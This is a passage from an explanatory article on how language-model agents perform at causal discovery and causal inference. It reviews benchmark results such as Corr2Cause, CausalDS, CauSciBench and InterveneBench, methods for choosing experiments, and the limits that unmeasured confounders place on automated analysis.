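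The loop would be much more valuable with real experiments in the fourth step, but also much slower. If the retention firm ran a trial of 1,100 customers in each round and waited three months for the results, 8 to 12 rounds would take two to three years and require 8,800 to 13,200 customers. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) is closer to this version: a language model writes explicit models of a mechanism, and a statistical procedure updates their probabilities using experimental data. This system predicted better than language models that forecast directly from the data, although it also used numerical fitting and simulation.

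### Why similar texts are hard to tell apart

A-CBO's designers wanted to keep the choice of graph away from the language model because of a theorem. It concerns "kernel-type" predictors, which score an answer by its similarity to examples they have seen. For a right and a wrong answer to the same question,

score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two texts look to the predictor, κ limits the size of the predictor's internal representation of a text, and B limits how steeply its score can change. The reasoning is the same as for a hillside, where two points close together on a gentle slope can't differ much in height.

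In a problem with d variables, the list of correlations grows roughly with d², while the right and wrong answers differ by only a few words. So δ shrinks like 1/d², and the largest possible difference in scores shrinks like 1/d. Going from 6 variables to 24 cuts that maximum difference to a quarter.

This result limits one kind of learner even when the text contains the answer, whereas the causal hierarchy theorem limits every learner when the data don't contain it. The result covers fine-tuning only in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the model's internal representations, and leaves open whether the limit applies to other training. It also doesn't rule out solving the problem by writing out intermediate steps, which is how recent models got good scores on Corr2Cause. It may therefore explain why some fine-tuned models fail, but it doesn't show that language models can't do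 the task.

### Corr2Cause with up to 24 variables

The researchers tested A-CBO on Corr2Cause and on an extended version with 7 to 24 variables. On the original, A-CBO raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, an open model, from 34.2 to 93.2. The starting score is surprisingly low, since the smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 77.5 in another study from a single prompt with good instructions. The two studies may calculate F1 differently, but some of the gain probably comes from breaking the problem into steps, which a better prompt can also do.

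The extended test has 18,000 claims. The table compares A-CBO with RoBERTa-Large, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1.3 million examples.

| Variables | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, accuracy | A-CBO with GLM-5.1, accuracy | True claims in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 69.7% | 91.4% | 16–27% |
| 11–15 | 58.2% | 88.7% | 30–40% |
| 16–20 | 45.8% | 84.2% | 43–46% |
| 21–24 | 35.1% | 79.8% | 46% |

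Every claim in the test portion is false, so a program that always answered no would score 100%. The last column suggests another reason for the fine-tuned model's decline. True claims become more common in its training data as the graphs grow, so it may have learned to say yes more often to large problems. The loop's effect is clearer from GLM-5.1's scores, which were 62.4% without the loop and at least 83.2% with it. The loop made GLM-5.1 better at rejecting false claims, but the test can't show whether the system would recognise a true one.

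### Training a model to choose experiments

Developers can also train the model itself to choose informative experiments, rather than relying on an outer program. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, did this with the game Twenty Questions. They rewarded a model for each question according to how much its answer should narrow down a fixed list of possibilities, using a larger model to estimate how likely each answer was. The trained model asked better questions, even about categories it hadn't seen in training, and also improved on a test of clinical dialogue. Both tasks involve gathering information by asking questions, not by intervening to change something. The skill may carry over to choosing interventions, but the study didn't test this.

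On the biology problems described earlier, the outer program chose more informative experiments than any model asked directly. Igoe and colleagues report that its advantage was largest on the genetic problems. On the drug problems, the program's best choices were statistically tied with those of the best leading models.

Cooper and Velasquez's ACE does train on interventions. It uses a learner that estimates how strongly variables affect each other. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model suggests four interventions, such as "set X2 to 1.3", and a program tries each one on a copy of the learner and measures how much the copy improves. The program then carries out the best suggestion, and the language model trains on the comparison between the best and the worst. Training on comparisons helps because the improvements shrink about 500-fold as the learner gets better. If the value of action a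 at time t is f(t) × g(a), a falling f(t) shrinks every reward but doesn't change which action is better.

On a system with five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard method that calculates expected information and 2.21 for random choices. It learned to make 99.8% of its interventions on the two causes of the variable that was hardest to model. With 30 variables, its best error during training averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choices, but its average error had risen to 4.13 by the end, with large differences between runs.

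Cooper and Velasquez assume that the causal graph is already known, so ACE learns how strong the effects are, not which variables have them. They also count only the interventions carried out, though the program collects data on all four suggestions during training. A simulator can produce that data without real experiments, but a firm would have to try all four suggestions on real customers.

### Agents that have a budget and don't use it well

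An agent that can run experiments may still run poor ones. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, each randomised experiment uses part of the agent's budget. Liu and colleagues report that raising the budget 125-fold increased the share of systems solved from 17% to 78%. The agents succeeded mostly by testing more candidates. They ran experiments that held the other variables fixed only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of runs. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown the causal graph and only had to measure the direct effects, it held no variables fixed in any of 15 runs.

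A written five-step procedure led three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still did worse than stronger models. Basic statistical tools helped several model families a lot. Advanced tools added little for models that hadn't mastered the basics. ACED's script, which ranked controls by correlation and then tested them in both directions, also suggests that a simple fixed procedure is a good place to start.

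Causal knowledge can make predictions much more accurate, but the agent also has to use what it learns. In a simulation in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), the squared error of a sequence-prediction model rose from 0.043 to 16.3 as hidden confounding increased, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.040. But in the same paper, an agent with the true graph scored only 45% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Highlighting the agent's current goal raised the score to 75% without changing the graph.

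### Identification and estimation

When the firm has only records, the analysis has two parts. Identification is working out which comparison would answer the question, and under what assumptions. For the retention calls, this means comparing customers within risk groups and not adjusting for satisfaction measured after the call. Estimation is calculating the result from that comparison, which here is 77.5%.

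Software is very good at estimation and can do part of identification. A library such as DoWhy can take a causal graph and work out whether the available variables are enough to calculate an effect, but somebody has to supply the graph. If an agent leaves out the arrows from risk to calls and staying, the software will do the arithmetic correctly and report that calls reduce retention by 15 points, give or take about 4. That margin covers only chance variation between samples, not the error from the missing arrows.

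A benchmark released in February 2026 scores the two parts separately. According to gentic.news' *New AI Benchmark Exposes Critical Gap in Causal Reasoning* (2026), a language model named the right general strategy in 84% of cases but specified the whole design correctly in only 30%. On a later version, with 174 questions about real datasets, GPT-5.3 scored 81% and 38% on the same two measures.

The danger for decisions is smaller than these low figures suggest, because the model passed only if it got every detail right. In 28 cases it chose the right strategy but misnamed the kind of average effect. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's margin of error 83% of the time and pointed in the wrong direction only about 1% of the time. More seriously, in 42 of the 108 incorrect designs the model left out a variable it needed to adjust for, which is how the retention firm would go wrong.

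### When the right answer is to refuse

Sometimes no calculation on the available data can give the causal effect, and a good analyst should say so. *CausalDS* tests whether agents do. It generates a structural causal model, a story describing its variables, and a table of data with measurement errors. The agent can write code to analyse the data but cannot see the causal model.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody measured it. The question is which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, and one permitted answer is that the effect can't be identified.

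If an effect can't be identified, the agent gets credit only if it declines to estimate it. Declining to estimate an identifiable effect counts as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by refusing everything. The table shows results for five of the 12 models on the harder of two exams. Numerical errors are relative to the size of the quantities, and lower is better.

| Model | Tasks with a single right answer passed, including refusals | Fixed set of such tasks passed in all three runs | Median numerical error |
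|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 86.6% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 81.4% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.9% | 81.4% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73.0% | 68.0% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 63.9% | 0.437 |

GLM 5.3 made the smallest numerical errors but was much worse than GPT-6 Astra at the other tasks, so skill at estimation doesn't guarantee skill at identification. *CausalDS* also reports that models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly refused only about half of the unidentifiable ones. All the models' margins of error were too narrow.

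Every model could work out the causal graph from the story, so the mistakes came later. The most common mistake was claiming that an effect could be identified when it couldn't, usually because of an instrument, which is a variable like the subsidy that changes whether farmers irrigate but affects erosion only through irrigation. With further assumptions, researchers can use the subsidy to estimate irrigation's effect on erosion for farmers whose choice depends on the subsidy, but not necessarily the average effect for all farmers.

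These tests are easier than real work in one important respect, because the agent reads in the story that soil permeability matters and wasn't measured. An agent working with the retention firm's database would have to notice on its own that motivation wasn't recorded.

### Analyses and study designs from published research

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) contains more than 300 questions from published research, textbooks and simulations. One question is how education affects earnings. People who study longer may differ in ways that also raise their pay, so the reference answer uses growing up near a college as an instrument. It estimates that each year of education raises wages by about 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 26%. An agent loses credit here for not using an instrument, whereas *CausalDS* often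 penalises agents for claiming an average effect from one. Training an agent only on *CauSciBench* might therefore make it too confident.

GPT-5 mini's average F1 for choosing the method was 82 on both the textbook and the simulated questions but only 54 on the real research. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the real research, at 65, and picked the right outcome variable 95% of the time, but the right variables to adjust for only 52% of the time. Ordinary regression can estimate an effect if the data include every confounder, but the models often used it where another design was needed. The lay summary of *CauSciBench* describes this as defaulting to methods that capture correlation.

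*Causal AI Scientist* tries to fix this by making the agent use a decision tree to choose a method and check that method's assumptions before calculating anything. It had the best average performance on *CauSciBench* across model families, though some leading models did better with other prompts.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes the data as well. It turns 744 published studies of policies into design problems. The model reads about a policy, such as a tax cut, and must choose a method, the groups to compare, the variables to adjust for and the assumptions. To limit memorisation, the main test uses 74 studies published in 2025. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of any single model, 0.578 out of 1, and chose the same method as the published study 49.3% of the time.

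Of the 74 studies, 42 use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. A program that always chose this method would match the published choice 57% of the time. A team of seven specialised agents built on GPT-5.1 raised the overall score to 0.665, but raised the rate of choosing the published method only to 51.5%. Two good researchers could choose different designs for the same policy, so a mismatch isn't always an error. The models are about a year old, and stronger ones may do better.

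### Where experiments and software stop

Some experiments would be wrong to run, such as randomly sending pneumonia patients with asthma home to find out how many die. Others need too many people. In the Nairobi clinics, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. By the sample-size formula above, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, for a total of more than twice as many as the trial followed.

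Software can't rule out a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose the calls do nothing for at-risk customers, but 80% of those with a long contract stay and only 40% of the rest. If half the called customers and a quarter of the uncalled ones have long contracts, 60% of the called customers will stay and 50% of the uncalled ones. Those percentages match the firm's table, so the software would report the same 10-point benefit. A negative control outcome, something the call can't have changed, might reveal that the groups differ, but finding no difference wouldn't prove them alike. The agent could at least report how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change its advice.

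Neither remedy helps an agent that doesn't notice its question is causal. Models became more cautious only after someone asked them to reconsider their advice from a causal perspective. The tool-necessity reward can make this worse because it penalises needless tool calls, and a judge that didn't recognise the causal question might treat a call to statistical software as needless.

Developers could build the check into the harness instead. Before an agent stops or expands a program such as the retention calls, the harness could require it to name the trial or comparison that supports the change and list what might confound that evidence. The agent could answer poorly, so developers would need to test whether the requirement changes its decisions, for example by rerunning it on the altered retention records.
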